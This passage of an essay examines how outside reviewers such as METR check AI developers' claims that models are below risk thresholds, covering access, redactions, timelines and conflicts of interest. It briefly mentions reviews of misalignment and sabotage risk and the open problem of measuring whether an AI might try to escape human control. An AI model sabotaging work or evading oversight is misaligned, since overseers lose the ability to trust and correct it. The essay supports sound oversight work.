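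An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but by far less than any reasonable margin for error. A reviewer who checked the gap would not have accepted a plain "not yet." The nonprofit METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July 15, the date the Risk Report covered.

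Cotra (2026) went further, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the private evidence. Anthropic had written in its S-1, a filing companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle whether an exclusion is justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the threshold exists because AI progress may become dangerously fast, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and few of its reasons.

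### Rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for these reviews. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their success should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers.

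Anthropic must give the reviewers its report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. The company may withhold material from them only for legal reasons, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers judge whether the evidence is sufficient, the reasoning is sound and Anthropic's redactions are reasonable. Apart from confidential details, they may publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct.

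These are good rules, but they bind Anthropic only if the trust asks for a review or Anthropic has found that a model is over the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly places a model below the threshold, it may also avoid the review that could have caught the mistake. As thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed parts of it anyway. Responding to an earlier version of the policy, Williams and Freund had warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" until broader outside review was possible.

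*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would show the public how thorough an audit was. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

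The level of an audit would affect how much trust an exclusion claim deserves. An auditor with a few weeks and only documents to review could find that Fenwick's evidence supports its claim about Heron Code. The auditor would need access to the company's systems to establish that Fenwick had not left out an unfavorable test run. Continuous checking would cost more and expose more confidential information, so it makes little sense for a model that is plainly weak.

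### What each reviewer can establish

| Reviewer | Can often establish | Usually can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether private records match the public claim, and how the model does on the regulator's own tests | Whether the developer chose the right tests, unless the regulator has its own specialists |
| Hired auditor | Whether the private evidence supports the claim | Whether the developer has withheld something |
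| Outsider with only the system card | Whether the stated reason fits the rule, and whether the published evidence supports it | Whether the model lacks the capability |

An outsider can refute an exclusion more easily than confirm one. If a biologist got dangerous help from the public version of Heron Code even once, that could be enough to refute Fenwick's claim. A hundred failed attempts wouldn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter had blocked its answers. Outsiders can do much more if the developer has published the weights.

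A hired auditor can ask for the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but has to stop work if the developer ends the arrangement. Regulators such as the European Commission can, within their legal powers, demand information and fine a company for misleading answers. But a regulator without biologists may not know which records to demand.

Employees can also act as reviewers. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them and to let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. Employees may spot a missing test that no outsider would know about, although they also risk more than outsiders do by objecting.

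### Access, time and secrecy

Reviewers have had very different levels of access, even to the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, basing it solely on Anthropic's internal report and calling their work relatively lightweight. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, who also get company computers and a place to work.

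Working inside a company also saves time, because reviewers can begin before the report is finished. METR took 52 days from the official start of its automated-research review to submit versions for publication, compared with the 30 days in Anthropic's policy. The sabotage review of Opus 4.6 took three weeks. More time would help reviewers but could delay a release, or leave people using the model before a public review is available. One compromise is to start with the premise most likely to fail and make early acceptance conditional on the rest.

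Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that access solves the main problem, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. Access that depends on the company's goodwill could also make reviewers reluctant to criticize, although METR disputed Anthropic's threshold claim in November, which is some evidence against this. A law guaranteeing access would be a stronger remedy, but a government would have to decide who is qualified.

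Secrecy limits what reviewers can tell the public. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's earlier reviews, although it never did. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see what was missing.

Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors have agreed methods, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see and criticize each other's evidence. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of its evidence would be useful to competitors or malicious actors. Both arguments have force, but they apply to different material.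 A company could publish the wording of a staff survey at almost no risk, while a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens might be dangerous.

### Payment and the shortage of experts

When a developer pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. A public body could instead collect fees from all developers and assign the auditors itself, so that an auditor could give a harsh verdict without losing its next job. But the public body would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and developers might resist sharing secrets with an auditor they had not chosen.

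*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes the more modest remedy of publishing facts about the auditors alongside their findings. It found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and kind of access to the model. Disclosure would help readers decide how much to trust a verdict, although it would not make a conflicted auditor impartial.

Social ties can create conflicts of interest, as payment can. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. But few people understand both frontier models and how tests of them go wrong, and many of those people know each other. Rules as strict as those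 for accountants could exclude a large share of the qualified reviewers.

The shortage is worse because exclusion claims cover many different subjects. METR did not deeply investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among several specialist reviewers, and the company also works with SecureBio. This uses scarce experts well, but someone still has to review the argument as a whole, because each specialist can miss errors outside their own part. For example, a biologist might confirm that Heron Code failed its biology tests and an AI specialist might confirm that the tests ran properly, without either asking whether they were the right tests.
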